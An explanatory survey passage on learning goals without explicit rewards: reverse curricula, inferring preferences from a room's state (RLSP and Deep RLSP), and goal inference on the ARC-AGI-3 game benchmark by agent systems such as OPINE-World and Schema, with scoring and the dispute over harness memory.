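A reverse curriculum depends on restarting the agent partway through a task, which is easy in a simulator or a piece of text. With a real robot, someone would have to put the ring halfway down the peg thousands of times. *Adaptive Curriculum Generation from Demonstrations* avoids this by training the policy in a simulator and then transferring it to the real robot. Restarting a language model also becomes harder once it acts outside its own text, because pasting in a record of its earlier steps won't undo a sent email or restore a deleted file.

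When a demonstration is available, an agent can imitate it instead of restarting near the goal. The program that learned Montezuma's Revenge from YouTube videos always played from the ordinary start and was rewarded for reaching the same states as the player in the video. This requires less control over the game, but the agent may copy the demonstrator's mistakes. An agent can also imagine backward steps instead of restarting, if it can learn an accurate backward model.

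The second requirement is a successful solution to start from. If the agent succeeds occasionally, it can find one by repeated attempts. An agent that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average, so a success rate of 1 in 2,000 means about 2,000 attempts. That is a lot of computation, but the agent has to do this search only once per problem and can then practise from many points along the same solution. Setlur and colleagues obtained their prefixes this way. Even counting this search, their method reached the same training reward with half the computation of its strongest competitor, which first imitated the successful solutions and then used reinforcement learning.

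If the agent never succeeds, the solution has to come from elsewhere. Qu and colleagues used solutions written by people, and Setlur and colleagues also got good results with solutions from a different family of models. Either way, somebody must be able to recognise a correct solution. Setlur and colleagues proved that adding prefixed problems doesn't change which policy is best, but the proof assumes that every prefix comes from a correct solution that the model is capable of producing. If the program that checks answers accepts a wrong one, a reverse curriculum will help the model learn to produce it.

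When nobody can supply a solution, the agent has to explore more systematically. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, November 2018) announced a method that also set records on Pitfall, one of the games on which OpenAI's method had failed. Go-Explore keeps a list of places the agent has reached, returns the agent to one of them, and explores from there. It needed no demonstration, but its original form still relied on being able to restart the game from any saved position.

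## Inferring what people want from the state they left behind

A household robot often starts work in a room that people have been arranging for years, so the room's state reflects what they wanted, even though nobody has labelled it a success. Lindner and Shah (2021), in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, give the example of walking into a room and finding an elaborate house of cards. You would take care not to knock it down, even if you had never seen one before. Someone must have built it, and nobody would put in that much work without caring about the result.

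People provide this evidence without extra effort, and it covers wishes that they tend to leave out of instructions. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine that a woman called Alice asks her robot to go to a purple door. The shortest route goes through a vase, which Alice forgot to mention. A robot rewarded only for being at the door has no reason to go round it. But if Alice has been walking about the room and the vase is still standing, she has probably been avoiding it.

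### How much an intact vase reveals

Suppose Alice can cross the room by two equally long routes, one of which goes through the vase. The robot considers two reward functions, which it initially treats as equally likely. In one, Alice doesn't care about the vase, and in the other, she loses 3 points for breaking it.

Shah and colleagues assume that people make better choices exponentially more often, as in the Bradley-Terry model. If Alice is indifferent, she goes round the vase half the time. If she cares, she goes round it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−3)), or about 95%. Treating each crossing as a separate choice, the vase survives three crossings with probability 0.5³ = 0.125 in the first case and 0.953³ = 0.864 in the second. Since the robot started with equal probabilities, Bayes' rule gives:

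P(Alice cares | vase intact) = 0.864 / (0.864 + 0.125) = 0.87

| Crossings | Vase intact if Alice is indifferent | Vase intact if she cares | Probability that she cares, given an intact vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 66% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 86% | 87% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 62% | 99.8% |

The evidence comes from what Alice would have done under the other reward function. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) contrasts an intact vase with a dusty one. Dust settles no matter what Alice wants, so a dusty vase reveals little about her wishes. The robot has to know this, because if it thought that vases stayed clean by themselves, it might conclude that Alice had made hers dusty on purpose.

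### Adding up the possible pasts

The method that Shah and colleagues developed, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), applies this reasoning to a whole room. It assumes that Alice acted for T steps before the robot arrived and that her reward function is a weighted sum of known features, such as the number of broken vases. For any set of weights w, the probability of the state the robot observes, s₀, is a sum over every past that could have ended there:

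P(s₀ | w) = Σ P(start) × Π [π(a|s,w) × P(s′|s,a)]

P(start) is the probability of the state in which Alice began. Π means multiplying the terms in brackets together over all T steps. In each step, π(a|s,w) is the probability that Alice chose action a, and P(s′|s,a) is the probability that this action led to the next state. With three crossings and two routes, there are eight possible pasts. Only one leaves the vase intact, so the example didn't need to add the probabilities of several pasts.

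RLSP starts with some reward weights and adjusts them step by step, rather than comparing a fixed list of reward functions. The adjustments aim to make s₀ more probable, with a mild preference for weights near zero.

The number of pasts grows quickly. With four actions and 20 steps there are 4²⁰ sequences of actions, or about a trillion. RLSP avoids listing them by calculating the probability of being in each state after one step, then after two, and so on:

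P(s′) = Σ P(s) × π(a|s,w) × P(s′|s,a)

This merges all the pasts that lead to the same state, but the program still needs an entry for every state. A room with 20 objects, each either intact or broken, has over a million combinations, even without counting where Alice is standing. For a robot whose joints can take any angle, the states cannot all be listed.

### Tests in small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five small grid worlds where the robot's stated reward function was incomplete. The robot maximised the inferred reward plus λ times the stated reward, and the researchers tuned λ for each test. They compared RLSP with following the stated reward alone and with two general rules for avoiding side effects. One penalises any change in the features. The other, relative reachability, penalises the robot for making states harder to reach than if it had done nothing.

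| Task | Stated reward only | Penalty for change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door without breaking a vase | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| The same, with a moving toy train | Failed | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Pick apples, with no stated reward | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Reach a door and keep the train powered, both stated | Succeeded | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeded |
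| The same, with only the door stated | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's usual route | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed |

The penalty for change led the robot to break the train immediately, because the train's position was a feature and a broken train stays still. RLSP gave the position almost no weight, since the train would have gone round its track whatever Alice wanted.

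In the apple task, Alice started with an empty basket, which now held two apples. RLSP inferred that she wanted apples in the basket, and the robot kept picking them. In the battery tasks, one of two batteries was missing and the train was still running. RLSP inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked having batteries, because the evidence hardly distinguished the two explanations. Despite this reward ambiguity, both explanations led the robot to put the remaining battery in the train.

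These tests show that the inference can work when its assumptions hold. The researchers designed the worlds to illustrate the method, and gave the robot the right features and an exact model of how each world works.

### When the robot is wrong about the past

In the failed test, the robot knew that Alice had started in a corner from which no sensible route passed the vase, so she would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it. In the earlier calculation, if an indifferent Alice would hit the vase on only 1% of crossings, the probability that she cares would rise only from 50% to 52% after ten crossings.

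The result changed when the robot didn't know where Alice had started and treated every state as equally likely. It then considered that she might have begun at the purple door, although she hadn't. The shortest route from there to her destination ran through the vase, so RLSP correctly inferred that she had avoided it. When the start was known, RLSP had also mistakenly given carpets a small positive weight because most routes to Alice's door happened to cross them. That weight fell to almost zero when the start was unknown.

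RLSP also needs an accurate figure for how long Alice has been acting. If the robot assumes ten crossings when there was only one, it will be 99.8% sure that she cares when the evidence supports only 66%. In Shah and colleagues' tests, assuming too short a time left the robot unsure what Alice wanted. Assuming too long a time did little harm to inferences about what to avoid, but it spoiled inferences about what to do. Someone who has picked only two apples in 100 steps can't have wanted them much. In the battery task, the train stops after ten steps without a new battery. A robot that assumed 100 steps therefore had to conclude that Alice had waited until step 98 to supply one, which no reward function explains well.

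The inference also depends on how competently people pursue their goals. Suppose Alice is so distracted that, even if she cares about the vase, the 3-point penalty affects her choices only a tenth as much as it normally would. An intact vase after three crossings then raises the probability that she cares to just 60%, but a robot that assumes normal attention will still put it at 87%.

Accidents can mislead the robot in the other direction. If a cat breaks the vase and the robot's model contains no cat, the robot will attribute the damage to Alice. After three crossings, the probability of a broken vase is 87.5% if she is indifferent and about 14% if she cares, so the robot will put the probability that she cares at 13%. Being busy can also look like a preference. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), which extended RLSP, points out that a messy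 room doesn't reveal how clean Bob would like it to be if he has had no time to tidy it.

Some preferences don't show in what people do. For example, people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but Shah and colleagues note that it is there in spite of human action, so RLSP wouldn't infer that anyone cares about it.

### A preference for leaving things alone

Even a correct inference doesn't determine what the robot should do next. RLSP assumes that Alice has already arranged the room to suit herself, so the inferred reward function will usually assign a high reward to the present state. Doing nothing is then an attractive policy. Shah calls this a "status quo bias" in his dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*.

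People normally give a robot a task because they want something to change, so the stated and inferred rewards are likely to conflict. If Alice asks the robot to clean a messy room, RLSP may infer that she likes the mess. A single weight, λ, determines how such conflicts are resolved, and it has no obviously correct value. The robot may also carry out the inferred task, such as picking apples, instead of the one Alice has just given it.

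Shah and colleagues suggest separating what Alice was trying to do from what she was trying not to disturb. The robot would adopt only the second. Observing several people with different tasks would be one way to tell the two apart, since they would probably all avoid breaking vases. In his dissertation, Shah treats the inferred reward as a first estimate that the robot revises as it interacts with the person. This makes the evidence from the room much less decisive, which seems right given how many assumptions the robot must make to interpret it.

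### Replacing the sum with simulated pasts

Lindner and colleagues extended RLSP to simulated robots with continuous movements. Their version, Deep RLSP, samples likely pasts instead of adding up all of them. It generates these pasts backward from s₀ the way Goyal and colleagues generate recall traces: one network, the inverse policy, predicts the previous action, and another, the inverse dynamics model, predicts the previous state. Goyal and colleagues' agent receives a reward function and uses the traces to learn control, whereas Deep RLSP uses them to learn the reward function.

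A third network, the feature encoder, converts each state into 30 numbers, which serve as features. Lindner and colleagues train it on random movements so that another network can reconstruct the state from those numbers. They couldn't learn the features from s₀ alone, because a single state contains too little information. A reward function that gave 1 for s₀ and 0 for every other state would explain s₀ but would be useless.

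The program then improves the weights by repeating these steps:

1. It trains a policy on the current reward function, and trains the inverse policy on that policy's actions.
2. It simulates several pasts backward from s₀ and adds up the features along each one.
3. From the earliest state of each simulated past, it runs the policy forward for the same number of steps in an ordinary simulator, and adds up those features too.
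4. It changes the weights in proportion to the difference:

change in w = α × (average features in backward runs − average features in forward runs)

Here α is a small number that sets the size of each change. Suppose the current reward function rewards breaking the vase. In a ten-step forward run, the policy breaks it halfway through, so the feature "broken vase" adds up to 5. In the backward runs it adds up to 0, because they end with an intact vase and a broken vase stays broken. With α = 0.01, the weight for broken vases falls by 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. Features that appear more often in the backward runs than in the forward runs gain weight in the same way. The changes stop when the feature totals in the backward and forward runs match on average. Someone with the resulting reward function would plausibly have behaved as in the backward runs.

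Errors build up in the backward runs, as in other methods that use backward models. Lindner and colleagues therefore start with runs of one step and gradually lengthen them to ten. Runs of up to 30 steps gave worse results.

Deep RLSP also leaves out some information that the exact method uses. If Alice is leaving San Francisco airport, the flight she probably took depends on whether she started in New York or Tokyo. Lindner and colleagues train the backward networks on trajectories from many starting points, so the simulated pasts don't reflect what the robot knows about where she began. In principle, the method could settle on a past in which nobody did anything and a policy that does nothing, but this didn't happen in their experiments.

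### Learning to run from one state

When Lindner and colleagues supplied the features by hand, Deep RLSP solved all the grid worlds that exact RLSP had solved. They then tested the full method in the MuJoCo physics simulator on a pole balanced on a cart, a two-legged runner called Half-Cheetah and a one-legged robot called Hopper. No people had acted in these simulations, so the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward function and took states from its trajectories.

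The researchers compared Deep RLSP with two other methods. The simpler one ignores the past and rewards the robot for having features similar to those of the observed state. GAIL, an established method for imitating demonstrations, received a full transition, including the action, for each state that Deep RLSP received. The table shows the true reward each method earned from one state or transition, averaged over three runs.

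| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP | Similarity to the state | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the pole | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah, run forward | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah, run backward | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper, attempt ends if it falls | 3,274 | 68 | 99 | 991 |
| Hopper, penalty if it falls | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

A single state can be enough to teach a robot to run, but simulating the past wasn't necessary for that. The simpler method of rewarding similarity to the observed state did better on average in every row except the pole. A MuJoCo state includes the speed of each joint as well as its position, so a state taken from a running cheetah already shows that it is running, and in which direction. With ten states, Deep RLSP scored slightly higher than the simpler method on running forward (6,917 against 6,245), but was still far behind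 on running backward.

The pole result is also weaker than its average suggests. Its standard error was 299, which implies that one run did well and the other two failed. For this task, the researchers also had to train the feature encoder and the inverse dynamics model partly on the expert's trajectories, because a randomly moved pole falls too quickly to show what balancing looks like.

The two Hopper rows come from the same policies. Deep RLSP's policies hopped forward but often fell, and in the first version a fall ended the attempt early. GAIL's policies stood still or fell over slowly, which earned more reward.

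### Skills that are hard to describe

The stronger evidence for simulating the past comes from two cheetah skills, moving slowly forward on the front leg and making big leaps. Nobody had a reward function for either skill, and another program had discovered both by exploring. The researchers gave Deep RLSP states from each skill and judged the results by watching videos.

From one balancing state, the cheetah learned to stay on its front leg and move forward in small jumps, although it sometimes dropped back onto its feet or fell on its back. Rewarding similarity produced nothing resembling either skill. When given one transition, the cheetah trained with GAIL balanced on its front leg and head but hardly moved forward.

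Jumping transferred less well. Given one state, the cheetah hopped erratically. With ten states its jumps were slightly bigger, and with 50 they matched the original fairly closely, though GAIL's jumps with 50 transitions were slightly smoother than Deep RLSP's. Lindner and colleagues suspect that a balancing state is more informative because the joints are moving slowly, which rules out a flip in progress. A cheetah in mid-air at high speed could be doing many things.

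These judgements are subjective, and the researchers' attempt to measure similarity numerically was inconclusive. The learned reward functions also seem to have been only roughly right. The policies in the videos had only limited training during the search for the weights, and when the researchers trained new policies more thoroughly on the final reward functions, the results got worse. The balancing cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips, and the jumping one moved very erratically.

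Lindner and Shah report that teaching the cheetah to run forward takes 750 comparisons made by people. Deep RLSP saves that work but requires a simulator and a lot more computation. It learned what the cheetah had done and reproduced it with the same body, but a household robot would have to apply what it learned about Alice to its own, different actions.

### Finding someone halfway through a task

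RLSP assumes that the observed state is the end of what Alice was doing, so if the robot arrives while she is baking, it may infer that she likes having flour on the worktop. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption in a model of how people infer someone's goal from a single picture. The person may be anywhere on the way to the goal, and the observer doesn't know where the person started or how long they have been travelling.

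The method considers every path to a possible goal that passes through the observed state, and assumes that the picture was equally likely to be taken at any point along the path. Suppose someone is standing on a square that is on both a four-square path to a blue gem and a ten-square path to a red one, and these are the only plausible paths. A random picture would show them on that square with probability 1/4 if they wanted the blue gem and 1/10 if they wanted the red. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that they want the blue gem is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.1), or 71%.

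Earlier researchers had simulated whole journeys from possible starting points and discarded those that missed the observed square. On a 7-by-7 grid, this took more than 300,000 simulated journeys per goal. Chandra and colleagues start at the observed square, trace one path backward and another forward to the goal, and join them, so no journey has to be discarded. Programs that render 3D scenes use the same technique when they trace light backward from the camera. On the simple grid, ten samples per goal gave comparable results.

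Harder problems needed more samples. In one, a person spelling a word with lettered blocks had to leave before finishing, and the observer had to work out the word from the blocks left behind. The researchers measured how far the ten-sample estimate was from one based on 1,000 samples, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The average distance was 0.36 for the blocks and 0.03 for the simplest grid. The older method's distance on the blocks was 0.99.

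Chandra and colleagues also asked 200 people in each of three experiments to judge similar pictures, and the model's answers correlated strongly with theirs. This supports the model as an account of how people reason, but people can share a mistaken assumption about someone's goal. Unlike RLSP, the method only chooses among listed goals, such as three gems, and doesn't estimate how much someone cares about a vase on the way.

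### Asking people to change the scene

Two newer methods use clearer evidence than the state of a room someone has left. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) shows a model several recordings of a user's past behaviour and the current instruction, then has it choose from a list of possible preferences. The model can see what the user did, so it doesn't have to reconstruct it, but someone has to make the recordings and write the list.

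In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, an October preprint by Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), the person changes the scene deliberately. The person moves an object while the robot's motion stays the same, so only the moved object can explain the edit. Their system, FERRET, combines these edits with ordinary corrections to the robot's movements, and can learn preferences about objects that those corrections alone can't express. If Alice moves the vase away from the robot's path, the robot knows who moved it, when, and where it was before, all of which RLSP has to assume or infer.

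## Games in which no goal is stated: ARC-AGI-3

In the household examples, somebody's actions before the robot arrived had left evidence of what they wanted. A video game without instructions has no such evidence. Its designers know what counts as winning, but the player has to discover it by playing. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests and competitions meant to measure AI's progress toward general intelligence, introduced a benchmark of 135 such games, described in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

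Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. A game has at least six levels, and each level ends when the player meets a win condition that is never stated in text. The first level is deliberately easy. In a public game called LS20, random play completes the first level about once in 355 attempts, far more often than the 1 in 10,000 that the designers set as their general limit for a level. Later levels add rules or combine earlier ones.

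The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also named each game with a four-character code, since a descriptive name might reveal the goal. Players have to rely on common knowledge of objects, shapes, simple physics and creatures that pursue goals.

An AI model receives a short prompt stating that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that after each action, the model gets a text version of the new picture and the current level number. An increase in the level number is therefore the only reward the model receives.

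The foundation tried each candidate game on ten members of the public and considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. It bases its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games on this test, so the claim doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester would score 48%.

### How the scoring works

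The score depends on how many actions the AI takes compared with a person who is also playing for the first time:

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the AI took to complete the level and h is the human baseline. To find h, the foundation ranks the people who completed the level by their number of actions and takes the middle one, or the slower of the middle two. If h is 10, an AI that takes 20 actions scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The cap limits what an AI can gain from a freak shortcut. (Squaring 1.15 gives 132%, although the paper's text puts the maximum for a level at 115%.)

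Later levels count for more, with a weight of 1 for the first level, 2 for the second and so on. Suppose a game has six levels with a baseline of 10 actions each, and an AI completes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions before getting stuck. Its score for the game is:

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 1.69 / 21 = 8%

The score for a game also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 6/21, or 29%, in this example. The overall score is the average over all games. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions on a level as a human, so a model that explores for too long never gets a reward.

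### Only the actions are known

In *OPINE-World*, a paper about a system that plays these games, Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, write the problem as three equations:

ω = g(s), s′ = T(s,a), r = R(s,a,s′)

The game has a true state s, but the player sees only a picture of it, ω. T gives a single next state because nothing in these games happens by chance. The player knows which actions are available, but not what they do, what the state consists of, or which transitions earn a reward.

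The corridor agent also started without knowing T or R, and it could learn good behaviour from a table of values. That approach fails here because every exploratory action lowers the score, and because values learned on one level don't apply to the new layout of the next. Working back from states already found to be valuable also fails, because a route to the end of level 1 doesn't exist in level 2. An agent can carry over only a general rule about what made the final state of level 1 a win. It needs an explicit guess at the win condition, G(s), which is 1 for winning states and 0 for all others.

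### Guessing the goal of one game

In a public game called FT09, the player clicks on squares to change their colours. Clue squares next to them show what colour each should be, and the player wins when every square matches its clue. A simplified version might have one clue square, four squares around it and two colours. All four squares start blue, and the clue shows that the top and right squares should be red.

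An agent that explores by clicking finds that the clue square doesn't respond and that the other squares switch between blue and red. It knows what clicking does, but not what the goal is. It thinks of several possible win conditions and tries three arrangements. The table shows whether each arrangement would win under each condition.

| Guess | Top red | Top and bottom red | Top and right red |
|---|---|---|---|
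| At least one square is red | Win | Win | Win |
| Exactly two squares are red | No win | Win | Win |
| All four squares are red | No win | No win | No win |
| The squares match the clue | No win | No win | Win |
| The top and right squares are red | No win | No win | Win |
| **What happens** | **No win** | **No win** | **Level completed** |

The first two arrangements rule out the first two guesses, one each. Until the agent completes the level, any condition it hasn't yet met fits everything it has seen. One such condition is "all four squares are red", which completing the level rules out.

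Two guesses still fit, so the reward remains ambiguous even after the agent wins. The next level can rule out one of them if its clue calls for different colours. The agent plans to match the new clue, and if that completes the level, only one of the five guesses remains.

The first completed level is informative because winning states are rare. The four squares have 16 possible arrangements. If exactly one of them wins and all are equally likely, a failed attempt rules out one arrangement, while a success rules out the other 15. A real grid has far more arrangements, so a single failure gives the agent almost no information. Because the first level is easy, the agent can in effect produce its own example of success and compare it with the states just before it.

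In later levels of FT09, a click may also change nearby squares. Matching the clue is still the right goal, but a plan that clicks each wrong square once will fail. The agent has to recognise that it was wrong about T while keeping its guess about R.

### OPINE-World: testing a guess by trying to win

OPINE-World, which appeared in July 2026, separates these two kinds of mistake by having the agent predict both the result of its plan and the reward. Courtis and colleagues built it around Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8, which maintains three records:

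- Notes in ordinary language contain hypotheses about the objects, rules and goal, including those the agent has rejected.
- A table counts what happened each time the agent applied an action to a type of object.
- A Python program predicts the next state and the reward. Its reward function pays out when the guessed win condition is true.

The program has to reproduce every transition and reward seen so far. If it doesn't, the language model uses the mismatches to repair it. A planner then uses the program to search for actions that should lead to a reward, and the agent carries them out, checking each result against the program's prediction. Courtis and colleagues call this goal-directed falsification. The planner can be used only after the agent completes its first level, because there is no example of a reward before then.

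| | Level completed | Level not completed |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted state reached** | The guess survives | The guess is wrong or incomplete |
| **Predicted state not reached** | The program is wrong, and the guess may be too | The program is wrong, and the guess remains untested |

According to its notes on a game called SP80, the agent guessed that filling three cups would win. It planned a sequence of actions to fill them, and all three filled as predicted, but it received no reward. It checked that it hadn't run out of moves and concluded that filling the cups was not the win condition. It later finished the game with a score of 100%.

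A plan aimed at a guessed goal won't test objects that the program treats as irrelevant, so the agent also needs a reason to explore. The table of counts supplies one. Suppose the agent has pressed "right" ten times, and the player's piece moved six times and stayed put four times. Since chance plays no part in these games, mixed results mean that the agent is overlooking something. In this case, it is whether there is a wall on the right. The system scores each group of observations with this formula:

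uncertainty = 1 − (count of the most common result) / (1 + number of observations)

If the agent doesn't distinguish an open way from a wall, its uncertainty about the action is 1 − 6/11, or 0.45. Separating the two cases lowers it to 1 − 6/7, or 0.14, where the way is open and 1 − 4/5, or 0.20, where there is a wall. The agent can then treat the action as understood and investigate something else.

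On the 25 public games, OPINE-World raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 1.5% to 78.4%. Courtis and colleagues then removed the table of counts and the guidance based on it.

| Version | Score | Levels completed, out of 183 | Games completed, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 78.4% | 160 | 20 |
| Without the counts | 58.2% | 126 | 12 |

Replacing the counts with random exploration lowered the score more than removing them did. In a shorter test with 400 actions per game, the full system scored 66.0%, the version without counts 53.0% and the version with random exploration 39.5%. On the first three levels of one game, the agent needed an average of 217 actions with persistent written notes and 438 without them, over five runs of each version.

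These ablations mostly concern T. The counts show which effects of actions the agent doesn't yet understand, and the largest losses came in games where the agent without counts never discovered a necessary rule. In the game CN04, it lined up the pieces' connectors exactly, got no reward, and kept trying similar arrangements. It hadn't understood how a button worked. To the agent, a missing rule like this can look the same as a wrong goal.

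### Schema: writing the rules as a program

In September 2026, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, presented a system that also represents a game as a program but gives the language model more control. The model decides when to revise the program, what to investigate and how to search for a plan. The program P has this form:

(ô′, z′) = P(z, o, a)

It takes the present observation o, an action a and a memory z of relevant earlier events. It returns an updated memory and a prediction of the next observation, including whether the level ends in success or failure. The agent works with the program in four ways:

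1. It writes or revises the rules in the program.
2. It replays the whole history through the program, which produces a list of every wrong prediction.
3. It searches within the program for actions that reach a chosen target, at no cost in real actions.
4. It carries out the plan one action at a time. At the first wrong prediction, Schema cancels the rest of the plan and shows the agent what happened.

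The target in the third step can be either a win or a situation in which two explanations predict different results, so the agent can plan an experiment as efficiently as it plans a solution. In LS20, for instance, the program predicted that a key would stay orange as the player moved, but the key turned blue. The agent had discovered that one of the objects changes the key's colour.

Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with the same models in ordinary coding software, which lets them keep notes and run programs. The table shows the scores on the 25 public games.

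| Model | Coding software | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high reasoning | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |

Without such tools, they scored between 1.2% and 20.2%. Claude Opus 4.8 did better with Schema than with OPINE-World, although the two teams ran their tests separately.

For the ablations, the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the highest human action counts.

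| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.9% |
| Written notes instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No check against the history | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| No check during a plan | 52.4% |

The largest drop came from letting the agent carry on after a wrong prediction. In one level of LS20, the agent assumed it could use a refuelling station more than once. It took another 42 actions after the first sign that this was wrong, and ran out of energy.

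The version without a search for plans best shows what the score measures. On level 5 of LS20, its program correctly reproduced all 252 transitions recorded before the level began, but the agent had to work out its route itself and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full system. If the human baseline had been 65 actions, this run would have scored (65/233)², or 8%, even though the agent's model of the game had passed every check.

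Zeng and colleagues also tested Schema on DiG-bench, a set of text games that hide both their rules and their win conditions. In some of the games, a player loses lives for wrong answers, so it has to test its hypotheses before answering. With medium reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games using Schema and lost 34 lives. Without Schema, it won 11 and lost 96 lives. With maximum reasoning, it won 21 games with Schema and 19 without, so the most capable model gained less from Schema when it had more time to think.

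### How people form hypotheses

People start without an executable program, yet many finish these games in a few minutes. To find out how, Liu, Warrier and colleagues had people think aloud while playing the public games. Their October 2026 study, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, covers 144 winning runs by 64 people. It compares these with 119 winning runs by OPINE-World, Schema and VISTA, a system that stores its observations and looks them up later.

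The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to help classify the purpose of each stretch of play. They checked 30 of the classifications by hand, and all were correct. The table covers actions meant at least partly to gather information.

| Purpose | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Testing a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Investigating a surprise | 9.8% | 4.8% |
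| Several of these at once | 0.1% | 35.5% |

People and AI systems tested hypotheses about equally often, but people more often tried something just to see what would happen. The size of that difference is uncertain because over a third of the AI systems' actions fell into the mixed category.

The same contrast appears in how people and the AI systems dealt with an unknown goal. Liu and colleagues found 57 occasions when a person hadn't settled on a goal, and on 36 of them the person had at least one candidate in mind. The AI systems had a candidate on 79 of 83 such occasions. In a game called AR25, for example, Schema noted that the goal was unknown and listed possibilities such as aligning a shape with a target or fitting it into a template. Feedback from the game then settled the question. Some of the difference may arise because these systems write their hypotheses down, while people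 don't voice every thought.

Players' first guesses often came from prior knowledge. In TU93, one participant assumed that a green endpoint was the goal and headed for it before anything in the game had confirmed this. Players also compared the games with others they knew, in 26% of the human runs and 22% of the AI runs. One person took an object in BP35 for a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, then dropped the idea when it didn't work. Schema interpreted FT09 through Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours. Lights Out is a good guide to how clicks spread in FT09's later levels, but its goal of turning every light off would be wrong for FT09.

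The people also described rules more loosely. In half of their runs, they left out a rule's exact conditions or timing, saying for example that an enemy "follows" the player. The AIs did this in 14% of their runs. A rough description can be enough to act on, and it leaves less to revise when a detail turns out to be wrong. But the study includes only winning runs, so it can't show how often a bad early guess leads people to give up.

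### The official scores and the dispute over memory

The results for OPINE-World and Schema come from the public games, which the foundation excludes from its official leaderboard. These games are easier than the private ones, and developers can study them in advance. The official scores come from 55 games that the foundation keeps private, although it tests models on them through the developers' servers.

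| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The first figure, the best score at release, comes from the April revision of the foundation's paper. The third comes from the foundation's July results page for Claude Opus 5. The last two, both records at the time, come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September.

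A harness is the software that connects a model to the game, passes on the model's actions and controls how much of the history the model can see. The foundation originally gave every model the same prompt and no tools. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need help designed for a particular task, and that a score achieved with such help measures the intelligence of whoever designed the help. In early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game TR87 from 0% to 97.1%, but the model scored 0% on BP35 with or without the harness.

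In July, OpenAI objected to how the official harness handled memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old messages instead of losing them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

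Unlike the Duke harness, OpenAI's settings contain nothing about these games, and the company uses them in its own products, so the foundation's argument against task-specific help doesn't really apply to them. The foundation still has a reason to want a common harness, because if each model runs with its own company's memory system, the scores reflect the memory systems as well as the models.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning in a form outsiders can't read, and condenses long histories. The two headline scores for GPT-6 Astra also came from runs with different amounts of reasoning, so the table below gives a fairer comparison.

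| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped a great deal with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. One would expect this if the model was using much of its effort to reconstruct earlier conclusions.

Memory is especially important for inferring goals because refuted guesses are part of the evidence. An agent that forgets what happened when it filled the cups in SP80 may fill them again. The low scores from the spring therefore don't show how well those models could have inferred a goal if they could remember their failures.

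### What the scores show about inferring goals

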